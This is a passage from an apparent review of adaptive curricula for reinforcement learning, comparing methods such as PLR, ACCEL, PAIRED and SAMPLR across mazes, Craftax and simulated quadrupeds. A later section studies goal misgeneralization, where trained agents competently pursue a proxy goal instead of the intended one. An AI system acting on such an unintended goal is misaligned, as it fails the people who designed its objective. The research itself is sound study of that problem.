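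MaxMC was the most reliable of the three scores, though it did poorly in JaxNav. One possible reason is that the agent replays a fixed set of scenes many times, so its best return is a better guide to what is achievable. Another is that few scenes should be impossible, since human drivers completed the recorded trips.

Learnability had its own bias toward scenes with few vehicles, which got the highest scores as training went on. A scene's success rate is the share of its vehicles that reach their goals, so the score is 0.25 if one of two vehicles fails but less than 0.05 if one of 20 does. Dense traffic can therefore score low even though it may offer more to learn.

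The scores based on human driving also sped up training, although they did not correlate with success or collisions over training as a whole. Koprulu and colleagues think that early in training, a large difference from the recorded drivers marks a difficult scene. They also averaged the rankings from two different kinds of score. Early in training, MaxMC combined with the stricter learnability did at least as well as either score alone. By the end, the combinations and their component scores had converged to the same performance.

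## Do adaptive curricula beat random environments on new tasks?

Most results come from papers that introduce a method and compare it with other methods. These papers differ in code, training budget and test levels, and researchers usually put more effort into their own method than into the baselines. A few studies run many methods under one protocol, so they are better evidence on whether choosing levels is worthwhile at all.

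### Two rewrites of the maze experiments

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *minimax*, rewrote the maze simulator and the main training methods to run entirely on a graphics processor, which cut a PAIRED run from 426 hours to 7. This speed let them tune each method separately, including domain randomization. They tried various learning rates, discount factors and other settings, with five runs per setting, and kept the combination that did best on three validation mazes.

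Even with tuning, domain randomization did far worse than PLR⊥ and ACCEL. A few months later, *JaxUED* reimplemented the same methods and found domain randomization about as good as the others. The table gives average success rates in the test mazes over ten runs. The last column is for training mazes with at most 25 walls.

| Method | Older code | *minimax* | *JaxUED* | *JaxUED*, 25 walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
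| Domain randomization | 62% | 55% | 69% | 54% |
| PAIRED | 52% | 63% | 61% | 17% |
| PLR | not reported | not reported | 72% | 47% |
| PLR⊥ | 71% | 82% | 66% | 46% |
| ACCEL | 75% | 83% | 72% | not reported |

Part of the difference may come from unfinished episodes. PLR runs each batch of levels for a fixed number of steps, then drops any unfinished episodes. It also restarts the same level whenever an episode ends, to estimate the level's score better. Domain randomization needs neither rule, but an implementation that shares code with PLR may impose both. In *JaxUED*, domain randomization has its own code, which carries unfinished episodes over to the next batch and starts a new level after each episode.

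The settings may matter just as much. *JaxUED* used the same learning rate, discount factor and entropy bonus for all methods, with values that Jiang and colleagues had found best for domain randomization. When they tuned PLR⊥ and ACCEL, they chose a learning rate three times as high, a discount factor closer to 1 and no entropy bonus. The near tie in the third column could therefore reflect settings that suit random levels.

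Even the size of the earlier gap is uncertain. *JaxUED* quotes success rates from the *minimax* library of 70% for PLR⊥ and 73% for ACCEL, compared with 82% and 83% in the table. With the lower figures, PLR⊥ leads domain randomization by 15 points instead of 27. The 7-point advantage of domain randomization with 25 walls is also uncertain. With standard deviations of 11 and 12 points over ten runs, it is only about 1.4 standard errors, though *JaxUED* describes it as significant.

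A much simpler change, playing more mazes in parallel, also improved results. When Jiang and colleagues raised the number from 32 to 2,048, success in the test mazes rose significantly for both domain randomization and the curricula. Larger batches make the gradient less noisy but require more simulation. A faster simulator may therefore provide some of the improvement that a curriculum gives in a small experiment.

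### Physics puzzles and survival games

In preliminary runs on Kinetix, the benchmark of physics puzzles, Matthews and colleagues found no improvement from PLR or ACCEL over domain randomization, although adaptive methods should help more in a richer level space, where more of the random levels are useless. They used SFL for their main experiments instead.

The way PLR and ACCEL score levels is a more likely cause of their failure there than hidden information. Both use the value network's predictions, while SFL measures success directly. The agent sees the whole scene, so hidden information can't explain the failure. A single policy could in principle do well on every level, so regret doesn't have to stagnate as it did in the T-mazes. The runs are thus evidence against these two methods more than against curricula in general.

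SFL also failed to beat random sampling in Craftax, the survival game with generated worlds. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* compares PLR, SFL and two forms of random sampling, using the same PPO agent and 2 billion training steps for each. One form of random sampling reuses a set of worlds for a while before drawing new ones, and the other draws a new world for every episode. The agent trained on a new world every episode had the highest average return of the four, at 41.6.

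The teachers in this comparison could choose only a random seed, which determines where terrain and resources lie. The seed does not change the rules of the game or the order in which an agent must acquire skills, so the hard parts of the game are equally hard in every world. SFL also made fewer policy updates because it used some of its steps to measure success rates.

### Fourteen methods on five walking robots

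The most thorough comparison is the quadruped benchmark that Gilewicz and colleagues published in October 2026. They trained five simulated robots with fourteen methods, running each combination five times, for a total of 350 runs. In each round, 256 groups of 32 robots practiced for one episode, with one level per group. Training lasted 300 million steps for W01-TEK and a billion for the other robots.

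Three of the methods do not adapt to the robot's performance. Uniform domain randomization samples terrain parameters from their full range. An easy version shrinks the features of every random terrain to a tenth of their size, and a mixed version shrinks each terrain's features by a random factor.

The terrain curriculum adapts a hand-designed method that has become standard for legged robots. Each group of robots keeps one random terrain for the whole run, and the method changes only the terrain's size, in steps of a tenth. The terrain grows by one step when at least half of the group succeeds, and shrinks when the robots cover less than half of the commanded distance on average. A group that masters the full-sized terrain continues at a random size.

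The other ten methods are PLR⊥, SFL, four versions of ACCEL and four of PAIRED. ACCEL starts from the same shrunken terrains as the easy version of domain randomization.

Each robot faced four sets of test levels: random terrain at quarter, half and full size, and the seven held-out families, such as staircases and trenches. For each of the 20 combinations of robot and test set, Gilewicz and colleagues identified a top group, which included the method with the best average and every method not significantly worse. The table shows how often eight of the methods were in a top group, and the success rates for two of the robots. "Random" here means terrain at quarter size.

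| Method | Top groups (of 20) | Go1, random | Go1, held-out | Barkour, random | Barkour, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform domain randomization | 0 | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Easy levels only | 4 | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Mixed difficulty | 7 | 61.2% | 42.5% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| Terrain curriculum | 13 | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| PLR⊥ | 0 | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
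| SFL | 5 | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |
| ACCEL | 11 | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
| PAIRED | 1 | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% |

Neither uniform domain randomization nor PLR⊥, which curates the same full-sized terrains, was in any top group. No method was in all of them. PAIRED was in the top group only on Spot, where all fourteen methods solved between 14% and 18% of the random levels.

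### What an easy start achieves

On Go1, without any curation, shrinking the training terrain to make the start easier raised success on random levels by 27 points over uniform domain randomization. Curating full-sized terrain with PLR⊥ raised it by 11 points, less than half as much.

The easy version also beat uniform domain randomization on full-sized terrain, which is what uniform domain randomization trains on. The similarity between the easy version's training terrain and the quarter-size test levels therefore doesn't fully explain its advantage. On full-sized terrain, uniform domain randomization solved 3.9% of Go1's levels, the lowest of all fourteen methods. PLR⊥ solved 8.3%, the easy version 13.2%, the mixed version 15.8% and the terrain curriculum 19.1%.

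Most of the full-sized terrains seem to be possible to cross but too hard at first. Gilewicz and colleagues also computed success rates over only the levels that at least one run of any method had solved. For the terrain curriculum on Go1, this raises the rate from 19.1% to 21.4%, which implies that roughly nine in ten levels had been solved by at least one run. On Go2 and Barkour, the same calculation implies that only a little over half had been solved, and the rest may be impossible for those robots.

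Uniform domain randomization taught Go1 robots to walk. On flat ground they succeeded 66% of the time, close to the roughly 70% they would have reached by following the commands perfectly. But they could not cope with even mild unevenness, plausibly because they fell on nearly all their training terrain whatever they did.

Starting on easy terrain was not enough to match the terrain curriculum on held-out terrain. The easy version and the curriculum solved almost the same share of Go1's random levels, but the curriculum was 7 points ahead on Go1's held-out terrain and 14 or 15 points ahead on Barkour's. A robot trained only on the easy version never practices on large steps, so it has no reason to learn to climb them.

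ACCEL offers a cleaner test of curation, because it begins with the same easy terrain and adds replay and edits:

| Robot | Easy levels, random | ACCEL, random | Easy levels, held-out | ACCEL, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 90.2% | 90.5% | 55.4% | 57.5% |
| Go1 | 61.6% | 53.7% | 38.6% | 45.1% |
| Go2 | 33.2% | 27.8% | 23.8% | 33.4% |
| Barkour | 59.5% | 54.7% | 28.3% | 38.3% |
| Spot | 14.1% | 17.4% | 8.0% | 17.1% |

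ACCEL did better on held-out terrain on all five robots, and each gap is at least three times its standard error. On mild random terrain it did worse on three robots. So once the start is easy, curation still helps the robots cope with unfamiliar terrain, though it sometimes makes them worse on familiar terrain. When ACCEL scored terrain by learning progress instead of positive value loss, it behaved much more like the easy version on Barkour, with 59.0% on random terrain and 30.1% on held-out terrain.

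The terrain curriculum and the mixed version both shrink random terrains by varying amounts, but only the curriculum adapts the difficulty to the robot, so comparing them shows the benefit of adapting. On Barkour, the curriculum was ahead by 24 points on random terrain and 9 on held-out terrain. On Go1, it was ahead by 3 points on held-out terrain and about equal on random terrain. It had no clear advantage on W01-TEK or Spot. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the curriculum uses only 256 terrains per run, while the mixed version draws new ones every round.

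Random terrain of mixed difficulty is thus a much stronger baseline than uniform domain randomization, and it takes no more compute. Researchers who compare a curriculum only with uniform sampling could easily credit the curriculum with an improvement that comes from the easier levels.

### PAIRED without its usual excuses

The benchmark removes two of the problems that hurt PAIRED in mazes. PAIRED's adversary now chooses all eight terrain parameters in one step instead of making 52 placements, and it receives an entropy bonus. PAIRED also simulates twice as many steps as the other methods, because the antagonist's steps don't count toward the budget. It still did worse than PLR⊥ on every robot except Spot.

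The regret estimate itself may be the cause. One variant replaces the adversary with ACCEL's buffer and edits but scores levels by the gap between the two agents. It solved 33.3% of levels on Go1's random terrain, while ACCEL solved 53.7%. It did better on held-out terrain, where it was in the top group for W01-TEK and Spot.

Behavior cloning had unpredictable effects. When only the protagonist imitated the antagonist, success on random terrain changed by at most 1.3 points on any robot. When each imitated the other, success on Go2 fell to 0.2%. The same method had the best results on all four of Spot's test sets, including 23.2% success on held-out terrain.

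### How far the quadruped results reach

The top groups are less exact than the counts make them seem. Each involves comparing the best method with thirteen others, for 260 comparisons in all, and Gilewicz and colleagues did not correct for this number. Even if all the methods were equally good, a 5% threshold would produce about 13 exclusions by chance, and probably more, because luck partly determines which method has the best average. A difference of one or two top groups between methods therefore means little, but the difference between 13 top groups and 0 is large enough to be meaningful.

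The training budget was also fixed. On Go1 and Barkour, success rates were still rising after a billion steps, so a method that starts slowly might overtake the others later. All methods used the same PPO agent and settings, so tuning each one separately might change the ranking.

Two of the methods in this benchmark differ from their original versions. SFL is implemented as PLR⊥ with learnability as its score. It lacks the large fresh sample of levels from which the original regularly rebuilds its buffer, so its results are better evidence about the score than about the complete method. The terrain curriculum normally uses separate types of terrain, such as stairs or slopes, and moves each robot up or down individually. Here it uses random mixtures of features and moves 32 robots together.

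The results also come entirely from simulated robots that can't see the ground. A robot with a camera could tell a passable step from an impassable one, and might lose less from practicing on terrain that is too hard.

### When hardly any random task is solvable

Random sampling produces at least some useful levels in the settings above, but it can do much worse. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues drew instructions and grid levels independently of each other, and only 2.7% of the resulting pairs are solvable. An instruction has one to five steps, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if it completes them all.

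One study compared domain randomization with PLR⊥ and ACCEL over five runs, using a large random sample of problems and 150 hand-designed ones. Some of the hand-designed problems contain traps. In one, the agent has to face a square but must avoid the one behind the locked blue door, because opening that door makes the instruction impossible to complete.

Agents trained by domain randomization solved almost none of the random problems. PLR⊥ and ACCEL did far better and reached similar averages, with ACCEL ahead on the worst problems. The difference is explained by their buffers, where the share of solvable problems grew throughout training to nearly 100%, faster with ACCEL. Both methods found the useful 2.7% using only the agent's own success, without a path search or any other check.

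Restricting instructions to objects in the level raised the share of solvable problems to 83.4% and let domain randomization match the curricula, at about 92% of test problems solved. PLR⊥ and ACCEL improved by only 1 to 3 points over their results with independent sampling. The restriction therefore helped domain randomization about as much as switching to an adaptive curriculum did.

The ratio of the two shares means that independent sampling needs about 31 times as many random problems to produce the same number of solvable ones. A curriculum can make up for that by replaying the few solvable ones it finds, which is most valuable when nobody knows a rule like this one. If a designer can remove most of the impossible problems in advance, the curriculum may add little.

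ACCEL also worked when it started with a single room, one object and a one-step instruction, and built every other problem by editing. It did well when it made 7 to 10 edits at a time, but success fell by roughly 15% with three edits and roughly 40% with one. A single edit often can't keep an instruction and its level compatible. For example, adding "open the red door" is useless until the level has a red door.

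Curation has limits here too. When the instructions could branch into alternative routes, PLR⊥ stayed well ahead of domain randomization, but success on the hand-designed problems dropped by about 35%.

### Levels that a language model writes

Choosing among seeds did not help in Craftax, which is hard because it requires a long chain of skills. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* presents DiCode, a method in which a language model writes new levels as Python programs. A program can place resources and enemies, give the agent equipment, weaken its enemies or set a goal such as making iron armor. The game engine stays the same, so levels can't add new physics.

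A generation cycle works as follows:

1. DiCode picks a parent from its archive of levels. The agent must solve the parent at least half the time and solve each of the parent's existing variations less than a quarter of the time. Among these candidates, DiCode favors those with high learnability.
2. The language model receives a description of the parent and the agent's success rates, both there and in the full game. It describes a new level in words and then writes the code.
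3. A short trial run removes programs that crash.
4. The agent trains on a mixture of new levels, archived levels and the full game, which always gets 20% of the steps.

An agent that reaches a level's goal earns a bonus of at least twice its recent return in the full game. Without this bonus, the agent collects easy rewards for eating or gathering resources and ignores the goal, so the language model can't distinguish a level that is too hard from one the agent isn't trying to solve.

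DiCode reached an average return of 48.6 over eight runs on 1,024 new worlds, 17% higher than the 41.6 for the agent trained on fresh random worlds. The differences on individual tasks were larger. DiCode's agents made iron armor in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best baseline, and reached the second underground floor in 32%, compared with 9%. They also defeated two kinds of late enemy that no baseline ever defeated, in 15% and 11% of episodes.

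The easier levels again seem to matter a great deal. In one early level, the agent starts with workstations already built and extra supplies, so it can practice making armor without first completing all the usual steps. A later variation removes these aids. When the language model could set goals but not change the world or its rules, the average return fell to 42.8.

Feedback about the agent also matters. When the language model was given neither the parent level nor the agent's success rates, it still produced varied levels, but the method reached only 41.1, about the same as the ordinary game's random worlds. The experiment removed both kinds of information at once, so it doesn't show which matters more.

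Choosing the parent at random lowered the average return only to 46.4, but the agent almost never succeeded against the late enemies. Smaller language models also produced worse curricula, with returns of 45.9 and 44.4.

DiCode's results differ in kind from the others because its teacher has knowledge that the baselines lack. The language model receives a description of the game, and its programs can change the rules, which no choice of seed can do. The comparison counts the agent's steps but not the language model's computation. The results are good evidence that a teacher with a richer level space can succeed where selection among random worlds fails, but weaker evidence about how to select levels within a given space.

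### How the evaluation shapes the verdict

Even a shared protocol has to define equal training, and different definitions favor different methods. Jiang and colleagues matched the number of policy updates. With their code, domain randomization took about 3 hours, ACCEL 4, PLR⊥ 5 and PAIRED 7, so if they had matched training time instead, domain randomization could have made more updates than any of the others.

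*JaxUED* matched simulation steps in its main comparison. It notes that earlier implementations hadn't counted the antagonist's steps in PAIRED, and had counted a replay and the scoring of edited levels in ACCEL as one update, which gave both methods extra simulation. Matching steps instead favors domain randomization over PLR⊥. PLR⊥ doesn't learn from new levels, so it makes only about half as many updates, and a run took 1.0 hours, compared with 1.5 for domain randomization. With equal time, PLR⊥ would have had about 50% more steps.

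The fair measure depends on which resource is scarce. The run times in *JaxUED* imply that updates took roughly twice as long as simulation, so counting only steps puts PLR⊥ at a disadvantage. On a slow simulator or a real robot, steps would be the scarce resource. The quadruped benchmark mostly avoids this problem because every method outside the PAIRED family took about the same time on a given robot. On Go1, however, ACCEL trained on only 786 million of its billion steps because it used the rest to score levels.

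The best-performing method can depend on the test levels. On Barkour, SFL solved about half as many mild random levels as the easy version of domain randomization. On held-out terrain, SFL came first and the easy version eleventh. Either test alone would favor a method that does poorly on the other. The maze studies run a similar risk because they have relied mostly on hand-made mazes for testing.

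All of these results are less certain because they come from few runs. In some Go2 runs, the robot never learned to walk, and ACCEL with learning progress averaged 28.0% on random terrain, with a standard deviation of 12.7 points across five runs. The 95% interval for its true average is therefore wide, from about 12% to 44%.

Significance tests can even favor a method with such inconsistent results. On W01-TEK's random terrain, PAIRED with two-way cloning averaged 70.3% with a standard deviation of 26.4 points, yet it made the top group because it was not significantly worse than the best method. The easy version of domain randomization did not make the group, although it averaged 90.2% and varied by less than a point.

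Ranking and scoring levels on the same few episodes also adds selection noise to worst-case scores. This error differs between methods, so it can hide real differences in performance. Suppose policy A succeeds 50% of the time on every level, while policy B succeeds 20% of the time on a quarter of the levels and 90% on the rest. On their worst quarter of levels, the true success rates are 50% for A and 20% for B, but ranking and scoring on the same four episodes per level gives 19% for both. Using separate episodes for ranking and scoring gives about 50% for A and 27% for B, which reveals the difference but slightly overestimates B.

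Gilewicz and colleagues use separate episodes in this way, and their best methods on mild random terrain mostly also did well on the worst quarter of it. On every robot except Spot, each method in the top group for the worst quarter was also in the top group for the average, so the leading methods had not raised their averages by sacrificing performance on the hardest levels.

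## Can a curriculum make an agent learn the wrong thing, or prevent it?

An agent that fails in a new situation may still be using its skills competently, but in pursuit of a goal that its designer did not intend. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. The mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, or slightly less if it takes longer. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so a mouse that heads for the corner and ignores the cheese does almost as well as one that looks for the cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse that learned to head for the corner still finds its way there, but gets no reward.

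If the cheese is away from the corner in only one training maze out of 1,000, ignoring the cheese barely lowers the mouse's average return, but its regret in that maze is close to 1. A teacher that selects levels by regret should keep choosing such mazes until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

### Two theorems about proxy goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn this argument into two theorems. They compare the true goal, reaching the cheese, with a proxy goal, reaching the corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one, as in a maze with the cheese in the corner. A level is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than $C$. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are $C$-distinguishing. A maze where walls seal off the cheese is non-distinguishing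 wherever the cheese is, because every policy earns zero true return there, so training on it cannot discourage the proxy goal.

Let $\alpha$ be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ the larger share after training. All returns lie between 0 and 1. The first theorem covers policies whose average training return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy goal perfectly after training, and its true return is then more than $\beta C$ below the best possible.

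The proof uses a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal everywhere and does badly on the true goal wherever the two conflict. It loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. After training, it loses more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of the levels. With $\alpha = 0.001$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.9$, its average loss is at most 0.001 in training and more than 0.9 afterwards.

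Under the second theorem, any policy whose maximum regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable has a true return within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on every distribution over the level space, however rare the distinguishing levels were in training. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole level, so a single policy can be optimal on every level and the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, and therefore on any average of levels.

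The first theorem shows only that goal misgeneralization is possible. Other policies with the same average return do follow the cheese, and the theorem does not establish which kind training will find. The comparison also favors minimax regret by assuming that its training comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every level, which is much harder than doing so on average. When $\alpha = 0.001$, a policy that loses more than 0.9 on every distinguishing level loses more than 0.0009 on average, so training for average return would also rule it out if that training came within 0.0009 of the optimum. The practical question is whether a regret-based teacher would rule out such policies sooner.

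### What the guarantee takes for granted

The reward must be correct on the rare levels. Suppose the designer had seen cheese only in the corner and so had written a reward for reaching the corner. A mouse that goes to the corner would then have zero regret in every maze, so the teacher would not correct it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in unusual cases, and suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in those cases.

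The simulator must also be able to produce levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one, though the designer doesn't need to know what the proxy goal is or which levels those are. If the simulator always puts the cheese in the corner, no choice among its mazes can help.

The teacher also has to find these levels. If it finds only levels whose regret is within $\delta$ of the highest, the guarantee weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + \delta$. If the mouse ignores the cheese and the teacher has never come across a maze with the cheese elsewhere, $\delta$ is close to 1 and the guarantee is useless.

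Hidden information weakens the guarantee further. The permitted shortfall grows by the regret that no policy can avoid on the worst levels, minus the same quantity on the levels the agent faces after training. In the earlier T-maze example, that difference is 1, which is more than an agent can earn in an ordinary maze, so the theorem guarantees nothing about ordinary mazes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show that maximin training, which looks for the levels with the lowest return, does not prevent goal misgeneralization. In most settings of their corner-maze experiments, about 80% of the levels the maximin teacher stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of random mazes with the cheese in the corner. The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary mazes.

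### The experiments in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three 13-by-13 grid worlds where the agent sees the whole grid. In Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Keys are scarce in most training levels, so picking up every key is a good habit. When keys are plentiful, the same habit leads to long detours. The table's last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed to produce the intended behavior.

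| Grid world | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10% and compared domain randomization with PLR⊥ and ACCEL. They ran both PLR⊥ and ACCEL with two estimates of regret. One is exact, because a graph search computes the best possible return on each level. The other uses the highest return the agent has achieved on the level, much like MaxMC. All methods trained for the same number of steps, but the regret-based ones took about twice as long because they also had to score levels.

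In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods produced the intended behavior when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret produced it in all three grid worlds at every share above zero, including one level in 100,000. The agents that failed still did well on ordinary levels, but on distinguishing ones they went to the corner or the dish, or collected more keys than they could use.

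The regret-based teachers worked by showing distinguishing levels far more often than random sampling would. With the published settings, ACCEL draws about 1.6 million new mazes during a run in Cheese in the Corner. If one in 100,000 is distinguishing, it encounters only about 16. PLR⊥ can only replay the ones it finds, while ACCEL can also make edited copies of them. In the main experiments, the edits moved walls and starting positions but never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so every distinguishing level in the buffer was either randomly drawn or an edited copy of another distinguishing level.

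Another version of ACCEL, whose edits could move the cheese to any position, prevented goal misgeneralization even when none of the randomly generated levels were distinguishing. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a designer who thinks of moving the cheese in the edits could also move it in the random mazes.

### Why ACCEL failed with estimated regret

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization, probably because the agent's best past return was a poor estimate of the best possible return. Suppose an efficient route through a maze with three chests earns 2.9, but the agent spends so long collecting keys that it averages 1.8 and has never earned more than 1.9. The true regret is 1.1, but the estimate is 0.1, so ordinary levels with more variable returns rank higher.

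The agent rarely gets a high return by chance on these levels, because it has to find several scarce chests quickly. In the cheese mazes, one lucky visit to the cheese is enough to show that a higher return is possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility made the problem worse in Keys and Chests, since it can fill its buffer with copies of levels that the estimate wrongly ranks highly.

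Learnability might work better or worse than this estimate, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues know of no study of it in this context. Once the mouse has mastered the ordinary mazes, a teacher using learnability would favor a maze where the mouse finds the cheese by chance in 5% of episodes, but it would ignore a maze where the mouse never finds the cheese.

### How far the results reach

Longer training did not make domain randomization perform as well as the regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, when one in 1,000 training levels was a distinguishing level, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were rarer, it still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. These longer tests used three runs per setting.

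The share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needs depends on how the agent perceives the level. In Cheese on a Dish, the network's input contained six copies of the dish's position but only one of the cheese's, which made the dish easier to learn about. When the input contained one copy of each, all methods, including domain randomization, were fairly robust even when few levels were distinguishing. The 10% and 1% in the table are therefore specific to these grid worlds. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, 2% was enough in a version of the platform game CoinRun.

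Agents that did well on average could still fail in particular cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one mouse per setting in a single maze, with the cheese in 122 different positions. Mice trained with the more advanced methods succeeded in more positions, but some mice still failed in some of them. The experiments used small, fully visible worlds and proxy goals that the researchers had built in. In a larger world, researchers may not know which levels to use to test for an unintended goal.

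### When the agent cannot see what has changed

Showing the mouse many mazes with unusual cheese positions does no harm, because the mouse can see where the cheese is. The same practice is risky when the unusual feature is hidden. Suppose an agent has to choose between an apple and a banana, and it can't tell which one earns a reward. In the real world it is the apple 70% of the time, so the best policy is to choose the apple. If the teacher makes the banana the right choice in 60% of training levels, the best policy in training is to choose the banana, which succeeds only 30% of the time in the real world.

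If the student always picks the apple, all its regret is on the banana levels, so a teacher that maximizes regret shows more of those. Once the student switches to the banana, the apple levels have the higher regret. If the process settles, the student guesses evenly, as in the T-mazes, and succeeds only 50% of the time in the real world.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift. A trained agent acts as if it had formed beliefs about the level parameters $\theta$ from its observations and actions so far, $\tau$, according to Bayes' rule:

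$$P(\theta \mid \tau) \propto P(\theta)\,P(\tau \mid \theta)$$

The curriculum changes $P(\theta)$, how often each kind of level occurs in training. This does not change the best action if the agent can tell from its observations which level it is in and the curriculum includes every level that can occur in reality. Otherwise, the agent's decisions can be wrong for the real world even if they are optimal for its training levels.

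The main example is a self-driving car on roads that may have black ice, which is nearly invisible. Suppose 5% of roads are icy, and the car slips slightly on 80% of icy roads and 10% of dry ones. After a slip, the true probability of ice is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. If half the training roads are icy, the agent acts as if the probability were 89%, and may drive too slowly in good weather.

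To test whether the problem occurs in practice, Jiang and colleagues built a game in which the agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then eats an apple or a banana. The apple is correct 70% of the time and the banana 30%, but the reward is 3 for a correct apple and 10 for a correct banana. Always choosing the banana is therefore better, with an average reward of 3.0 compared with 2.1 for always choosing the apple.

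Domain randomization used the right proportions but had trouble teaching the agent to get through the rooms, and its average return stalled at about 1. PLR⊥ did even worse. The share of levels in which the apple was correct varied widely during its training, so the better choice kept changing. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) treats such shifts in the level distribution as a source of instability on top of the changes that come from the agent's policy.

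A simple fix worked well in the fruit game. The teacher kept control of the rooms, but the program drew the correct fruit at random with the true probabilities. Agents trained this way learned to choose the banana whenever they reached the last room, and they got through more rooms than the other agents.

### Practicing on ice without expecting it

The same fix is less useful for driving. If the program draws ice at its true frequency, the agent gets little practice on icy roads, where it most needs to improve. Jiang and colleagues therefore developed Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR), which lets the teacher choose icy tracks but corrects what the agent learns from them. In their racing experiment, it works as follows:

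1. The teacher picks a track, possibly with much more ice than usual, and the agent starts driving.
2. At each time step, SAMPLR copies the car's exact physical state into a second simulator.
3. In the second simulator, it redraws the ice on all the parts of the track that the car has not yet reached, using the true frequency of ice and what the car has encountered so far.
4. The second simulator carries out the agent's action, and the agent learns from the resulting reward and next state.
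5. The car in the first simulator continues along the track that the teacher picked.

The agent thus gets into situations that are rare in reality, but it learns which actions are best there given the true odds. In the experiment, the track consists of tiles. The ice rate varies from track to track around an average of 1 in 16, following a Beta(1, 15) distribution. After $N_+$ icy tiles and $N_-$ dry ones, the expected share of ice on the rest of the track is

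$$\frac{1 + N_+}{16 + N_+ + N_-}$$

This is about 6% at the start and rises to about 31% after ten icy tiles and ten dry ones. The agent can therefore learn to slow down on a track that has proved icy, without expecting ice everywhere.

Jiang and colleagues trained agents for 5 million steps and tested them on Formula 1 tracks with different amounts of ice. The table gives average returns over ten runs. "True ice frequency" here refers to the simple fix from the fruit game.

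| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomization | PLR⊥ | PLR⊥ with true ice frequency | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR did as well as the simple fix under normal conditions and significantly better than every other method when at least 40% of the track was icy. PLR⊥ had the lowest average in every row because it showed the agent less ice than domain randomization did, which is the opposite of the problem in the self-driving example. Returns are higher on dry tracks, so the agent has more return to lose there and the estimated regret tends to be higher. A regret-based curriculum may therefore leave an agent unprepared rather than too cautious.

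SAMPLR requires the true distribution of the hidden parameters and a simulator that can restart from any state. The experiment also gave it a perfect model of the odds of ice. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a program could learn such a model from data, but mistakes in the model would affect the agent's decisions. They also prove that, at equilibrium, the policy is nearly optimal under the true odds, even on levels that rarely occur.

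### Generated levels that drift from the target

A curriculum can also break a pattern that the designer wants the agent to use. In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) built mazes in which green moss tends to grow near the goal and lava far from it. The agent sees only its immediate surroundings, so the best policy is to search where moss is dense and avoid areas with lava. They generated 512 training mazes with this pattern, but the simulator can also produce mazes without it or with the opposite pattern.

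When an agent trains only on the 512 mazes, the risk is instead that it memorizes them. In Procgen, Garcin and colleagues used a simple classifier to identify which of 200 training levels an agent was playing from the activity inside its network. The classifier was right 49% of the time after uniform sampling and 35% of the time when training favored levels with large value errors, as PLR does. Agents whose levels were easier to identify tended to lose more performance on new levels. A network has to recognize the training levels to predict returns exactly on every one. PLR moves on from a level once those predictions become accurate, which reduces memorization but does not eliminate it.

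Generating more levels reduces memorization too, but the new levels may not follow the intended pattern. Garcin and colleagues propose data-regularized environment design (DRED) to reduce memorization while keeping new levels close to that pattern. DRED trains a variational autoencoder, a generative model, on the 512 mazes. The model encodes each maze as a point in an abstract space, and DRED decodes points between pairs of mazes to create new ones. It discards any new maze that the agent has not solved at least once. Training starts on the original mazes and gradually shifts to the whole buffer, with priority for mazes with large value errors.

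The next table gives success rates over five runs in new mazes from the same distribution, unusual mazes with less moss and sometimes more lava, and mazes nine times as large.

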